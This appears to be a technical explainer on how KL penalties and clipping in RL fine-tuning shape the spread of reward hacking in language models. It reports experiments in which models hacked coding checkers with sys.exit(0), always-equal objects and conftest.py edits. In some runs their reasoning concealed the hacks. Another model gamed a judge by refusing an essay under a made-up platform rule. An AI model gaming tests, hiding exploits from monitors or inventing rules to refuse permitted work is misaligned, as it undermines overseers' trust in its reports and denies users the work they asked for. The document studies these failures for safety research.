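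At the first step after sampling, the reward term adds A∇log π_θ, so the penalty reduces the coefficient on the token from A to A − β(1 − π_ref/π_θ). If the token has become more likely than in the reference model, π_ref/π_θ lies between 0 and 1, so the reduction never exceeds β. In the group of sixteen with one exploit, the exploit's advantage was about +3.9. A penalty with β = 0.04 lowers that by at most about 1%, whether the decisive token has become ten times or ten million times as likely as in the reference model.

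The average over fresh samples shows which divergence the term does penalise. Summing over all possible next tokens v,

$$\sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\Big(1-\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)}{\pi_\theta(v)}\Big)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(v)=-\sum_v\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(v)=\nabla\,\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

The 1 in the bracket drops out because probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The remaining expression is the gradient of KL with the two models in the opposite order. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, derived this and called the resulting regularisation incidental, since it comes from a term that Schulman's estimator includes only to reduce noise. (They call KL(π_ref‖π) the reverse KL, while other papers call it the forward KL, so it is safer to write out the order.)

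The order of the two models in the KL penalty matters a great deal for a rare exploit. KL(π‖π_ref) averages over the trained model's samples, so it is large when that model often does something the reference model almost never did. KL(π_ref‖π) averages over the reference model's samples, where the exploit hardly appears. If an exploit grows from one in a thousand answers to 50%, KL(π‖π_ref) is about 2.8, and if it grows from one in a million to 50%, about 6.2. KL(π_ref‖π) is about 0.69 in both cases, because ordinary answers lose half their probability either way.

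### Where the exploit settles under each form

In the two-outcome model, the push on the exploit's log-odds z is kq(1 − q) without a penalty. Subtracting the penalty from the reward, which I will call the reward form, gives

$$\Delta z=k\,q(1-q)\,\big[1-\beta(z-z_0)\big]$$

where z₀ is the exploit's log-odds under the reference model. The pull grows with the logarithm of the drift, and the exploit stops growing when z has risen by 1/β, which is the exponential formula again. GRPO's loss form gives

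$$\Delta z=k\,\big[q(1-q)-\beta(q-q_0)\big]$$

Here the exploit settles where q(1 − q) = β(q − q₀). When q₀ is tiny, this reduces to 1 − q ≈ β, so the exploit appears in a fraction of about 1 − β of answers. The general formula in Tang and Munos for the optimum under KL(π_ref‖π) gives the same result. It is βπ_ref(y)/(λ − r(y)), with λ chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. In this formula, two answers with equal rewards have the same denominator, so they keep their reference odds under either form.

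The table gives the exploit's final share of answers in the two-outcome model. All entries are arithmetic.

| β | Reward form, exploit starts at 1 in 1,000 | Reward form, exploit starts at 1 in a million | GRPO's loss form, either start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 99.9% |
| 0.02 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 98% |
| 0.04 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 96% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 2.2% | 90% |
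| 0.2 | 13% | 0.015% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | under 0.001% | 50% |

When the KL penalty is weak, the exploit takes over under both forms, though the loss form leaves slightly more ordinary answers. Only the reward form works as a defence at strong settings. With the loss form, β must reach about 0.5 to hold a rare exploit to half of the answers, however rare it was at first, and a penalty that strong would also suppress much of the honest learning.

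Under the loss form, the restraint on the exploit is fragile because nearly all of it comes from the few ordinary answers that the model still samples. The penalty's pull on a token is capped at β only when the token is above its reference probability. Below it, π_ref/π_θ is greater than 1 and has no upper limit, so the penalty pushes the token back up, sometimes very hard. Once the exploit fills 96% of answers, the share of ordinary answers has fallen from nearly 100% to 4%, and each one sampled gets an upward push of about 24β. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports severe instability and gradient spikes when training a different kind of language model with this estimator, as one would expect from an unbounded push. Dividing by the group's standard deviation also shrinks the surviving share of ordinary answers. With groups of sixteen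 and β = 0.04, the exploit settles at about 99% instead of 96%.

### What papers that compared the two forms found

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) confirms the derivation but notes that, although GRPO's term follows the gradient of KL from the reference to the trained model at each token, the text before each token comes from the trained model and not from the reference. Tang and Munos make the same point and add that a penalty computed token by token ignores how an early choice affects later drift.

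The reward form adds up the drift over the whole answer, while the loss form penalizes each token separately. This makes no difference when a single token decides the exploit, but it weakens the loss form further when the exploit needs several unlikely tokens. Suppose training has made the three unlikely choices of 1% each nearly certain. In the reward form, the penalty on the first choice approaches 3β ln 100, or about 13.8β. In the loss form, each choice carries only its own penalty of at most β, and tokens that the reference model would also have written after the first unlikely choice carry none.

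A KL penalty's effect on an exploit depends on whether the penalty is in the loss or the reward, and on which estimator it uses. If a developer puts the plain log ratio log(π_θ/π_ref) in the loss, its average gradient is zero, so the penalty adds noise without restraining the policy at any β. Shah and colleagues saw training become unstable in several runs with this configuration. Putting GRPO's estimator in the reward instead led to partial or complete collapse at every β from 0.05 to 1. A penalty in the loss can produce the same logarithmic pull as one in the reward if it uses half the squared log ratio, ½(log(π_θ/π_ref))². *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) lists a hybrid with the value of GRPO's estimator and the gradient of the squared one. A recipe published with only its β therefore omits much of what determines the penalty's effect on an exploit.

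Shah and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with the two stable configurations: the plain log ratio in the reward, and GRPO's estimator in the loss. The reward version scored higher on every evaluation. For Qwen at β = 0.05, the average relative gain was about 6% on mathematics and 19% on university science questions outside the training domain. In both versions a larger β lowered the scores, and on a test of predicting the inputs and outputs of code, training without a penalty did best. The researchers treated the checker as always correct, so these results concern accuracy, not hacking. During training, KL(π_ref‖π) stayed lower under the loss version than under the reward version, which is consistent with the derivation that GRPO's term penalises this quantity.

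When the trained model stays close to the reference, the two orders of KL are nearly equal. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with β = 0.001 and found that both forms gave similar curves of performance against drift. They also used the penalty alone to pull an 8-billion-parameter model towards a much larger one that started far away. The correct gradient reduced the divergence steadily, while GRPO's version made little progress. When an exploit goes from one answer in a thousand to half of all answers, the drift at one token is large, even if the rest of the answer hardly changes. An average over thousands of ordinary tokens could make that drift look small.

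The averages above also assume that samples come from the current policy, which stops being true after the first gradient step on a batch. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that GRPO's KL term should then be weighted by the token's current probability divided by its probability when the batch was sampled, and that GRPO omits this weight. Recipes with many updates per batch therefore depart further from the intended penalty.

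### What removing the penalty changes

Without a KL penalty, an exploit spreads sooner and nothing in the objective holds the policy close to the reference. In the two-outcome model, the penalty causes only a small delay. At β = 0.04, an exploit that starts at a frequency of one in a thousand takes about 4.5% longer to reach one half under the reward form, and about 2% longer under the loss form, than with no penalty. At β = 0.1, the reward form adds about 14%. The exploit spends most of its time at very low frequency, where it is still close to the reference and the penalty has little effect. The delay becomes long only when β approaches the threshold of 0.145.

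A weak KL penalty may slow honest learning more than it slows a short exploit, because the penalty adds up over all the tokens that change. An exploit that needs one unlikely token, with a starting probability of one in a thousand, can add at most about 6.9 of drift, the natural logarithm of 1,000. An honest solution may require the model to reason differently throughout. If each of 2,000 tokens in a long chain of reasoning drifts by an illustrative 0.01 on average, the total is 20. This is compatible with Ackermann and colleagues' claim that the KL penalty slows training. It would also make a weak penalty a poor defence, even where its effect on training speed is easy to see.

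A KL penalty pulls the policy's mix of accepted answers back towards the reference model's mix. It keeps acting after nearly all answers pass, when the mix would otherwise stop changing, but it acts slowly. In GRPO's form, its pull on the log-odds is at most kβ, which at β = 0.001 is 1/250 of the reward's largest push, k/4. Training would reach the optimum if it ran long enough, but a run of a few hundred steps may stop far short of it.

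Li and colleagues measured how far the mix of answers moves when training follows the reward alone. They trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 multiplication prompts, a setup small enough to compute the probability of every possible answer at each step. Planted wrong answers made up 12.8% of accepted answers before training. When the checker accepted each planted answer on only one prompt, that share fell to 2.5%. When it accepted the same planted answer on all 64 prompts, the share ended at 16% on average, but this rise is not reliable because the ten runs varied widely and their median was 11%. At three times the learning rate, the planted answer's share rose in all ten runs, by 60 percentage points on average.

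The difference arises because prompts share parameters. Training on a prompt that accepts the wrong answer makes that answer more likely on every prompt, and training on one that rejects it makes it less likely. At the KL optimum, the share would have stayed at its starting value in all these cases. Removing the KL penalty lets the mix move in either direction, so it does not always increase hacking. The exploits that gain are those that work on many prompts, such as overwriting a test function.

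### When a small drift can buy an enormous reward

A KL penalty may also fail to prevent over-optimisation even when developers implement it correctly and choose β carefully. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as the true value of an answer plus an error, and its result depends on how often extreme errors occur. If the error is light-tailed, meaning roughly that the probability of an error falls very quickly with its size, loosening the penalty gives policies of arbitrarily high true value. If the error is heavy-tailed, so that this probability falls more slowly, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model.

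Suppose, as an invented example, that the chance of a reward error above t is 1/t². One answer in a million from the reference model then has an error above 1,000. A policy that produces these answers 1% of the time gains at least 10 in average reward, and its KL(π‖π_ref) is about 0.08. If it instead moves 1% of its answers to errors above a million, which the reference model produces once in a trillion answers, it gains at least 10,000 and the KL is about 0.22. The gain grows a thousandfold while the penalty less than triples, because the penalty grows with the logarithm of the answer's rarity. The other 99% of answers are as good as before, so the policy looks normal most of the time. With light-tailed errors, extreme rewards are so rare in the reference model that the KL penalty for moving toward them exceeds the reward gained.

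*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) found this pattern in constructed examples with adjustable tail heaviness. With a KL penalty and a heavy-tailed reward, the reward used in training kept rising with drift, while a more trustworthy score rose at first and then collapsed. Penalties based on higher-order Rényi divergences, which belong to the same family as KL but put more weight on large probability ratios, behaved more smoothly. They address the weakness directly because the penalty for moving answers to very unlikely outcomes grows faster than it does under KL.

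Whether the objection applies depends on the reward. Kwa and colleagues measured several reward models and found their errors consistent with light tails, though they warn that future rewards may differ. A checker that returns 0 or 1 cannot produce an error above 1, so its errors cannot be heavy-tailed and the catastrophe they describe cannot occur. Their reassuring result for light-tailed errors, that true value grows without limit as β falls, does not carry over either, because the true value of an answer is also bounded. A pass-or-fail checker still fails in the way the exponential formula describes, because the exploit's reward of 1, though modest, is many times larger than β. The heavy-tail argument matters more for rewards without a ceiling, such as a score proportional to a program's speedup, where one exploit of the timer could earn more reward than all honest improvements combined.

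## Has a KL penalty slowed hacking in experiments?

In the most direct test, language models learned to hack under most of the penalty strengths the researchers tried, and they learned sooner when the penalty was weaker. This broadly agrees with the theory, in which a weak penalty delays an exploit a little and hardly changes how common it becomes. But the researchers repeated few of the runs, so part of the delay may be due to chance.

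### Three planted hacks

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, March 2026) comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. The team tried to reproduce a 2025 Anthropic result with open models. Anthropic's models had learned to hack coding tasks and then behaved badly in unrelated tests. The AISI team varied the KL penalty because it seemed to change the models' written reasoning in early runs.

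They trained two Olmo 3 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's two open-weight GPT-OSS models, with 20 and 120 billion. The tasks came from CodeContests, a collection of competition programming problems. The team removed the problems that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model, could solve in one attempt. In a later post, they put the trained model's success rate on such problems below 2%, so almost every attempt without an exploit failed.

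The checker accepted three exploits. An answer could return an object that compares as equal to anything, including the expected output. It could call `sys.exit(0)`, which ends the program with a success code before the tests check anything. Or it could write a file called `conftest.py`, which the test software loads automatically, and use it to change the reported result to "passed". In the main runs, the system prompt described the exploits and included a request not to use them. This deliberately made the exploits easy to discover, so the runs mostly measure how fast and how far an exploit spreads.

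Each rollout earned 1 for putting its reasoning inside the required tags and another 4 for passing the tests in the right format. This weighting matters mainly early in training. Suppose that in a group of sixteen, eight rollouts ignore the format, seven use it and fail, and one uses it and hacks. Calculated from the reward rules, the hack's advantage is about +3.5, compared with +2.4 if both rewards were worth 1. Once every rollout uses the format, the weighting makes no difference, because the algorithm divides advantages by the group's standard deviation. Raising the reward for a pass from 1 to 4 therefore does not make the KL penalty four times weaker, as it would if training used raw rewards.

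The team trained all four models with DAPO, which normally has no KL penalty, but added back GRPO's penalty with its coefficient β set to 0, 0.005 or 0.02. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, they ran a second sweep that extended β to 0.1 and varied how the prompt described the hacks, from subtle hints to full code.

### What changing β did

All four models learned to hack at most values of β. In the second sweep, the 32-billion-parameter model learned to hack faster with a lower β, and a low β combined with a detailed description in English led to hacking most consistently. Golechha and colleagues report the difference in speed in one sentence and don't estimate its size.

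One result in the first sweep points the other way. In reply to a reader, one of the researchers confirmed that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model did not hack without a penalty. The same model learned to hack with a penalty of 0.02. Elsewhere, the post describes the model's hacking rates at these two strengths as similar, but that comparison used a system prompt stressing that the reasoning must match the output, which may explain the discrepancy. The reader also reported a 100% hack rate after 300 steps in their own runs of this model without a penalty. The outcome of a single run can evidently vary for reasons unrelated to β.

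The final hack rate is also unstable. One run of the 32-billion-parameter model learned to hack and then lost the behaviour. In some long runs, the reward collapsed to almost nothing and the model then learned to hack a second time, more robustly. The researchers do not know why. A comparison of final hack rates across β would therefore depend on whether each run stopped before, during or after such a collapse.

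The prompt affected how soon the model learned to hack, even when the penalty stayed the same. The team trained the 7-billion-parameter model at β = 0.02 with six endings to its system prompt, some forbidding hacks and others inviting them. It learned to hack with all six, soonest when the prompt invited hacks. The two-outcome model predicts this if the invitation raises the exploit's starting frequency.

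Removing the penalty did not always lead to hacking either. In a separate series of experiments, the team left the hacks out of the prompt and fine-tuned each model on about 70,000 invented documents that described them. They set β to 0, and raised the upper clip bound and the group size to encourage exploration. Both Olmo models learned to hack in both of their runs, but neither GPT-OSS model did. When the team accidentally combined the documents with the prompt that described the hacks, all four models learned to hack.

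In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov also trained without a KL penalty, and their 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model did learn to hack, without being given documents or hints. Their environments were more varied, and they changed the mix of tasks during training to help the model find its first exploits. They didn't compare values of β, so their runs don't show the penalty's effect. But the same model, trained without a penalty in both projects, hacked only in theirs, so the environment can have a larger effect than β had in the AISI sweep.

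### A delay larger than the theory predicts

The two-outcome model predicts a delay much too small to notice. With GRPO's form of the penalty, an exploit that starts at one answer in a thousand takes about 1% longer to reach half of all answers at β = 0.02 and about 5.5% longer at 0.1. (Both figures are arithmetic.)

Run-to-run variation is much larger, as Deng and colleagues' repeated LeetCode runs showed, so a handful of single runs would not reveal a delay of 1% or even 5%. The pattern in the AISI sweep is therefore either partly chance or a sign that the penalty slows hacking in some way that a calculation about one decisive token leaves out.

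The second possibility is plausible because the model uses the same parameters to produce thousands of tokens. A penalty that keeps its reasoning close to the reference model could also hinder changes to the few tokens that carry the exploit, although nobody has tested this in these runs. The AISI team measured the penalty at roughly 2% to 3% of the total loss with β = 0.02, and they cite work by Vassoyan and colleagues (2025) in which a KL share of 1% was enough to constrain exploration. If that applies here, the penalty may slow hacking mainly by making the first exploits rarer in the samples, before the growth that the two-outcome model describes.

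The sweep does not show whether a run that did not hack at a high β would have hacked later. The theory predicts that it would, because none of these weights is strong enough to suppress an exploit on problems the model cannot solve. Testing this would require continuing runs well past the point where the unpenalised model starts to hack.

### Hacks that the reasoning does not mention

Models trained with and without the penalty differed more clearly in the reasoning they wrote before their code. In some of the March runs, a model trained with β = 0.02 reasoned as if to solve the programming problem, then submitted a hack. The same model trained without a penalty more often described the hack before submitting it. The researchers call reasoning unfaithful when it does not match the output. They did not claim that the penalty caused the difference, because they had only two such comparisons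 and had not repeated them with more random seeds.

A reader then tested one of the released models by deleting its reasoning and letting it continue from there. All 20 sampled answers still hacked. Without its reasoning, the model did badly at solving the problem but still wrote the exploit correctly, so the reasoning did nothing to produce the hack, at least in this model. Twenty samples from one model is a small test, but the hack rate would have fallen if it had depended heavily on the reasoning.

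In June 2026, UK AISI published a follow-up with more runs. It included three pairs of runs of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model that were identical except for the KL penalty, and in every pair the run with the penalty showed more unfaithful reasoning. The March caution about seeds therefore no longer applies to the Olmo result. It still applies to Qwen2.5-32B, which was tested once and whose rate of unfaithful reasoning rose from about 70% without the penalty to nearly 100% with it. A language model judged whether the reasoning matched the output, and its error rate is unknown. The hack rates do not depend on that judgement because a program can detect the three exploits.

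A KL penalty too weak to stop the hacking can still change the model's reasoning. A hack earns the same reward whether or not the reasoning mentions it, so once the model can produce the exploit without planning it, the reward no longer favours reasoning that describes the hack. The penalty weakens the reinforcement of tokens that training has made more likely than they were in the reference model. Reasoning that plans a hack contains many such tokens, while an ordinary attempt at the problem contains very few. Because the reward doesn't offset this difference, even a small penalty can shift the model towards reasoning that leaves out the hack. The exploit itself also departs from the reference model, but its reward is large enough to outweigh the penalty.

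The AISI team favours a similar explanation, that the penalty suppresses reasoning about the hack, and two further runs support it. When they applied the penalty only to the final answer, the rate of unfaithful reasoning fell by about half, so the penalty on the reasoning tokens is not the whole cause. In the other run, they kept the penalty on all tokens but subtracted 0.5 from the reward for unfaithful reasoning, compared with the 4 that a successful hack earned. The model kept hacking, and its reasoning described the hacks. The divergence on the reasoning tokens also fits this explanation, as it was much lower in the unfaithful run than in the run that rewarded faithfulness.

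Models can also hack silently without a KL penalty. Yudelson and Ivanov used none, and their GPT-OSS model often wrote "let's cheat" before a hack, but Kimi K2.5 never explicitly announced that it would cheat. Kimi's most common exploit was writing the expected outputs directly into the code, which takes little planning. The Qwen result, with 70% unfaithful reasoning at β = 0, is further evidence that the starting model matters.

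This side effect could mislead a developer who estimates the hack rate by searching the model's reasoning for plans to cheat. The developer would find fewer such plans with the penalty on and might conclude that it had slowed the hacking, but in the AISI runs the exploits were still in the code. UK AISI also found that the models with faithful reasoning scored about three times higher on its tests for misbehaviour outside the coding tasks. It tentatively suggests that a model that reasons its way to each hack learns something more general than one that has memorised three tricks. The KL penalty may therefore limit how far hacking generalises while making it harder to detect, although this evidence comes from a small set of follow-up runs.

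It is not known how often this happens in commercial training. UK AISI points out that the developers of leading proprietary models do not publish whether they use a KL penalty. The three exploits were also simple and worked on every problem, so they were easy to memorise. If a model had to work out an exploit afresh for each task, it would need its reasoning to do so, and the reward would then reinforce reasoning that describes the hack. UK AISI expects reasoning to stay faithful in that case, even with a penalty.

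### A penalty against a language-model judge

In the second experiment, a language model judged the answers, where RLVR would use a program. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained models on general instructions, such as writing an essay, and the judge scored each answer from 0 to 9. They fine-tuned the judges to imitate gpt-oss-120b, a stronger model that they treated as the gold standard. When hacking occurred, the training judge's score kept rising while the gold-standard score fell.

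For the KL test, they used the largest of their judges that score without reasoning first, a fine-tuned Qwen3-14B. Its agreement with the gold standard was high, about 88 on a scale where 100 is perfect. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against this judge with GRPO, using KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The trained models showed a similar pattern of hacking at every weight, as measured by the gold standard.

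The paper's account of the training judge's scores is harder to interpret. It reports that the models earned high scores when the penalty weight was larger than 0.01. A heavier penalty should make high scores harder to reach, so "larger" may be a mistake for "smaller". If so, the two heaviest penalties did limit the training judge's scores but did not protect the gold-standard score. That would be worse than having no effect, because the penalty would have reduced reward without improving quality.

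Better judges did more than the penalty to slow hacking. Among judges that score without reasoning, larger ones generally delayed the hacking and let the gold-standard score peak higher before it fell, but all of the models that Liu and colleagues trained with these judges were still hacking severely by the end. With judges that reason before scoring, the gold-standard score kept rising, but this rise also came from an exploit. The Llama model had learned to refuse the task, invent a platform rule that forbade it, and add a note praising its own refusal. When asked for a 350-word essay on personal habits, it refused, claiming that a policy banned writing essays, and gpt-oss-120b gave this answer full marks.

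The gold standard can be fooled, so a rising gold-standard score does not prove honest work. A falling score is still good evidence of hacking, and the KL sweep relied on this. But it does not show how many answers used a particular exploit, as the AISI's count of three known hacks does. Kwa and colleagues showed that heavy-tailed reward error can defeat a KL penalty of any strength, but this is probably not the cause here, since the judge's score cannot go above 9.

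Liu and colleagues note that their result agrees with *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2023 paper by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. That paper introduced the experimental design, in which a gold-standard scorer stands in for human judgement and a weaker model trained on its preferences supplies the reward. As training continued, the reward from the weaker model rose while the gold-standard score eventually fell. Adding a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold-standard score. The study was done before RLVR became common, and it concerned reward models, whose errors vary from answer to answer. Still, doubts about the KL penalty as a defence against over-optimisation are older than the recipes that dropped it, and developers who dropped it for other reasons gave up a safeguard that lacked a strong experimental record.

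### Which penalty the experiments tested

Neither experiment provides much evidence about a strong penalty placed in the reward. The AISI team trained with TRL, an open-source library, and describes its penalty as the kind used in GRPO. Liu and colleagues used another library, verl. Shah and colleagues list both libraries among the widely used ones that have spread incorrect gradient estimators for the KL penalty. If both teams kept the standard GRPO term, which seems likely, they tested the form of the penalty that hardly depends on how rare an exploit used to be.

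The form of the penalty would probably not have changed the outcome at the weights the two sweeps used. In the two-outcome model, both forms let a one-in-a-thousand exploit take over at β = 0.1, and their predictions differ sharply only at about 0.2, which neither sweep reached. An experiment at that strength could test whether the reward form holds hacking down without losing more accuracy than developers would accept. It would need to use an exploit that the prompt does not mention and measure accuracy on honest problems as well as the hack rate.

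## How does clipping limit an exploit's growth, and what does a higher upper bound change?

Clipping limits how much reward the model can gain from making a token more likely within one batch. Rare tokens reach that limit soonest, so a higher upper bound mostly helps unlikely answers, which exploits usually are at first. If token ratios stop at the bound, raising it from 0.2 to DAPO's 0.28 cuts the number of batches an exploit needs to become common by about a quarter. No published experiment appears to vary the upper bound and measure a hack rate, so the case for any effect on hacking rests on this arithmetic and indirect evidence.

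### The clipped objective case by case

The sign of the advantage and how far the token's probability ratio has moved since sampling determine whether the objective's clipped or unclipped product is smaller.

| Advantage | Ratio below 1 − ε_low | Ratio between the bounds | Ratio above 1 + ε_high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (the rollout beat its group) | pushes the token up | pushes the token up | no push |
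| Negative (the rollout did worse) | no push | pushes the token down | pushes the token down |

The exploit from the earlier group of sixteen has an advantage of about +3.9. With both bounds at 0.2 and a ratio of 1.1, the clipped and unclipped products are both 4.29, so raising the token's probability still increases the objective. At a ratio of 1.5, the unclipped product is 5.85 and the clipped one is 4.68. The objective uses the smaller product, which stays at 4.68 if the ratio rises further, so the token's gradient is zero. At a ratio of 0.7, the objective uses the unclipped product, 2.73, and still rewards raising the token's probability.

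For a failed rollout, the clip stops lowering a token's probability only after it has fallen by a fifth. The upper bound therefore affects only tokens that training is promoting, and the lower bound only those it is demoting. Training code such as nano-verl's *Recipe* for DAPO minimises a loss, so the signs are reversed and the code keeps the larger of two losses, which has the same effect.

### Why the bound is not a hard limit

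Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's ratio past the bound, but the ratio can still go past it. With an upper bound of 1.2, a token at a ratio of 1.19 still gets its full gradient, and a large step can take the ratio to 1.5. That token's term in the objective then does nothing to bring the ratio back down. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of training with random rewards, notes that clipping puts no hard bound on the parameter update, and *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) makes the same point about the ratio.

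Gradients from other tokens can also raise a clipped token's probability further, because all tokens share the model's parameters. If an exploit works on many prompts, its probability ratio may be past the upper bound on one prompt and still below it on another, and the gradient from the second prompt can make the exploit more likely on both.

The failed rollouts in the same group also raise the exploit's probability, because making an ordinary token less likely makes the exploit token more likely. In the two-outcome model, with one exploit in a group, the failures supply a share of the total push on the exploit equal to the exploit's probability q. Only this share remains when the clip cuts off the exploit's own term. An exploit at 1% then keeps about 1% of its push and one at 40% keeps about 40%, so the clip restrains an exploit best while it is rare.

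The clip cannot act on the first update after sampling, so the bounds have no effect in a recipe with one update per batch, such as DeepSeekMath's. Recipes that split the batch into mini-batches clip less than the number of updates suggests. DAPO's recipe samples 8,192 rollouts per batch and makes 16 updates on 512 rollouts each, using every rollout once. If an exploit appears in only one rollout, its token can reach the bound only if updates on other rollouts have already changed the token's probability. At the Qwen environment's starting rate of 0.09%, a batch of that size would contain about seven exploits, enough for earlier mini-batches to raise the token's probability before later ones train on it.

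### How much growth the bounds allow

The clip applies to each token separately, so its effect on a whole answer depends on how many unlikely tokens the answer needs. At the usual upper bound, the probability of an exploit that depends on one rare token can grow by a factor of 1.2 per batch. If the exploit needs five rare tokens, its probability can grow by a factor of 1.2⁵, or 2.49. At DAPO's bound of 1.28, that factor rises to 1.28⁵, or 3.44.

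The table compares the upper bounds in several recipes. The last column gives the number of batches a one-token exploit needs to grow from 0.1% to 50% of answers, assuming it appears in every batch and reaches the bound exactly each time. All growth figures are calculated, not measured.

| ε_high | Where it is used | One token, per batch | Five tokens, per batch | Batches from 0.1% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
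| 0.2 | the usual default | 1.2× | 2.49× | 35 |
| 0.28 | DAPO | 1.28× | 3.44× | 26 |
| 0.4 | *Scaling Up RL* | 1.4× | 5.38× | 19 |
| 10 | *DeepSeek-R1*, first stage | 11× | no practical limit | 3 |

Many batches contain no copy of a rare exploit. Suppose the exploit starts at 0.16%, like the rarest keyword in Prime Intellect's experiment, and each batch has 128 rollouts. If every batch that contains the exploit raises its rate as far as the clipping bound allows, and the other batches leave its rate unchanged, the exploit takes an average of about 53 batches to reach 50% with an upper bound of 0.2 and about 40 with 0.28, which is again about a quarter fewer.

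These figures apply to a clip that is always active. If updates are too small to reach the bound, raising it changes nothing, and if steps often overshoot the bound, the learning rate matters more.

The lower bound matters when a developer repairs the checker or starts to penalise the exploit. The exploit's advantage then turns negative, and its token can lose at most a fifth of its probability per batch before clipping removes the gradient that pushes it down. Going from 50% back to 0.1% would take 28 batches on the same assumptions.

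A strong KL penalty in the reward restrains elaborate exploits more than it restrains one-token exploits, but the clip allows elaborate exploits to grow faster in each batch. An elaborate exploit still has to appear in a rollout before it can grow, and that may take far longer than the growth itself.

### DAPO's argument for a higher bound

*DAPO* raises the upper clipping bound because entropy collapsed in its first GRPO runs, which it attributes to a fixed ratio limit affecting low- and high-probability tokens differently. With a bound of 0.2, the objective stops rewarding increases in the probability of a token that starts at 0.01 once it reaches 0.012. A token at 0.9 would reach its limit only at 1.08, which is impossible, so it can rise to 0.999 without restriction. Clipping therefore limits the growth of tokens the model rarely chooses but not of those it already favors.

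They also found that the tokens that hit the upper bound had an average probability below 0.2. This supports the argument, although part of this result follows from arithmetic, since a token whose probability starts above 0.83 can never reach a ratio of 1.2.

The team kept the lower bound at 0.2 because raising it would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens towards zero, and the model would stop sampling them. With the upper bound at 0.28, entropy stayed higher and the samples were more varied.

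Clip-higher improved accuracy only slightly. The team added its techniques one at a time to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on AIME 2024 after each. Plain GRPO scored 30%. Leaving over-long answers out of the loss raised that to 36%, and clip-higher then raised it to 38%. The largest gain, from 42% to 50%, came at the end, when the team stopped training on prompts where all answers passed or all failed. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so clip-higher's two-point gain is less than one problem. The team averaged each score over 32 repetitions of the test, which reduces the noise from sampling answers but not the differences between training runs.

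*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports a broader sweep, in which the final reward rose with the upper bound up to a best range and then fell. It describes losses like GRPO's and DAPO's as highly sensitive to this bound. A reward curve cannot show whether a higher bound also helps exploits, because the checker gives correct answers and successful exploits the same score.

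### The tokens that a higher bound frees

DAPO calls unlikely tokens "exploration" tokens, and they often include the start of an exploit, such as the fake `run_tests()` in the Qwen environment. The bound depends only on the ratio, and the advantage depends only on the checker's result. A higher upper bound therefore gives a new honest method and a new exploit the same extra room to grow before clipping if they start with the same probability.

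Raising the upper bound should speed up hacking on hard problems and help honest solutions pull ahead on easy ones, because the clip first restrains whichever accepted answer is growing faster. On a hard problem, where exploits outnumber honest solutions, that is usually the exploit, so clipping makes its lead grow more slowly. On an easy problem it is usually the honest solution, so clipping makes the exploit fall behind more slowly. These predictions come from the two-outcome model with an honest solution added, where each answer depends on one token. Real honest solutions involve many tokens, so the clip may restrain them less.

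Some later methods loosen the limit on unlikely tokens more selectively. *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that even with DAPO's bound, tokens at positions where the model was very uncertain still often hit the upper clip, while tokens at positions where it was confident, mostly formatting and useless code, tended to hit the lower one. The method sets both bounds according to the entropy at each position, so that token probabilities can rise further where the model is uncertain and fall further where it is confident.

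An upper bound based on entropy may not give an exploit's first token extra room to grow. If the model gives the ordinary continuation a probability of 99.9% and the exploit 0.1%, the entropy at that position is only about 0.008, so the method would treat the position as confident. A uniform bound of 0.28 would give the same exploit the full extra room. Basing the bound on entropy might therefore help honest exploration more than exploits of this kind, although Liu and colleagues measured accuracy, not hacking.

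The closest experiments on hacking don't isolate the effect of the clip bound. UK AISI raised the upper bound together with other settings in its runs that taught models about the hacks through invented documents, so the runs don't show what the higher bound did on its own. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), which used the model's own confidence as one of the rewards, varied the group size, the sampling temperature, the KL weight and the number of passes over each batch, but not the clip bound.

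Detecting the effect would take many runs, because a saving of about a quarter is roughly the size of the error Deng and colleagues made when they predicted the onset of hacking from earlier runs of the same recipe. The runs would also have to use the same model. Khalifa and colleagues found hack rates of 17% for Qwen3-8B and 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B after the same training, measured on HumanEval, a set of programming problems outside the training task.

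### Clipping lowers entropy even when the reward is random

Clipping also changes how varied the model's answers are, whatever the reward. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* by using a coin flip instead of a checker to set the reward. They trained small models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with no KL penalty or entropy bonus.

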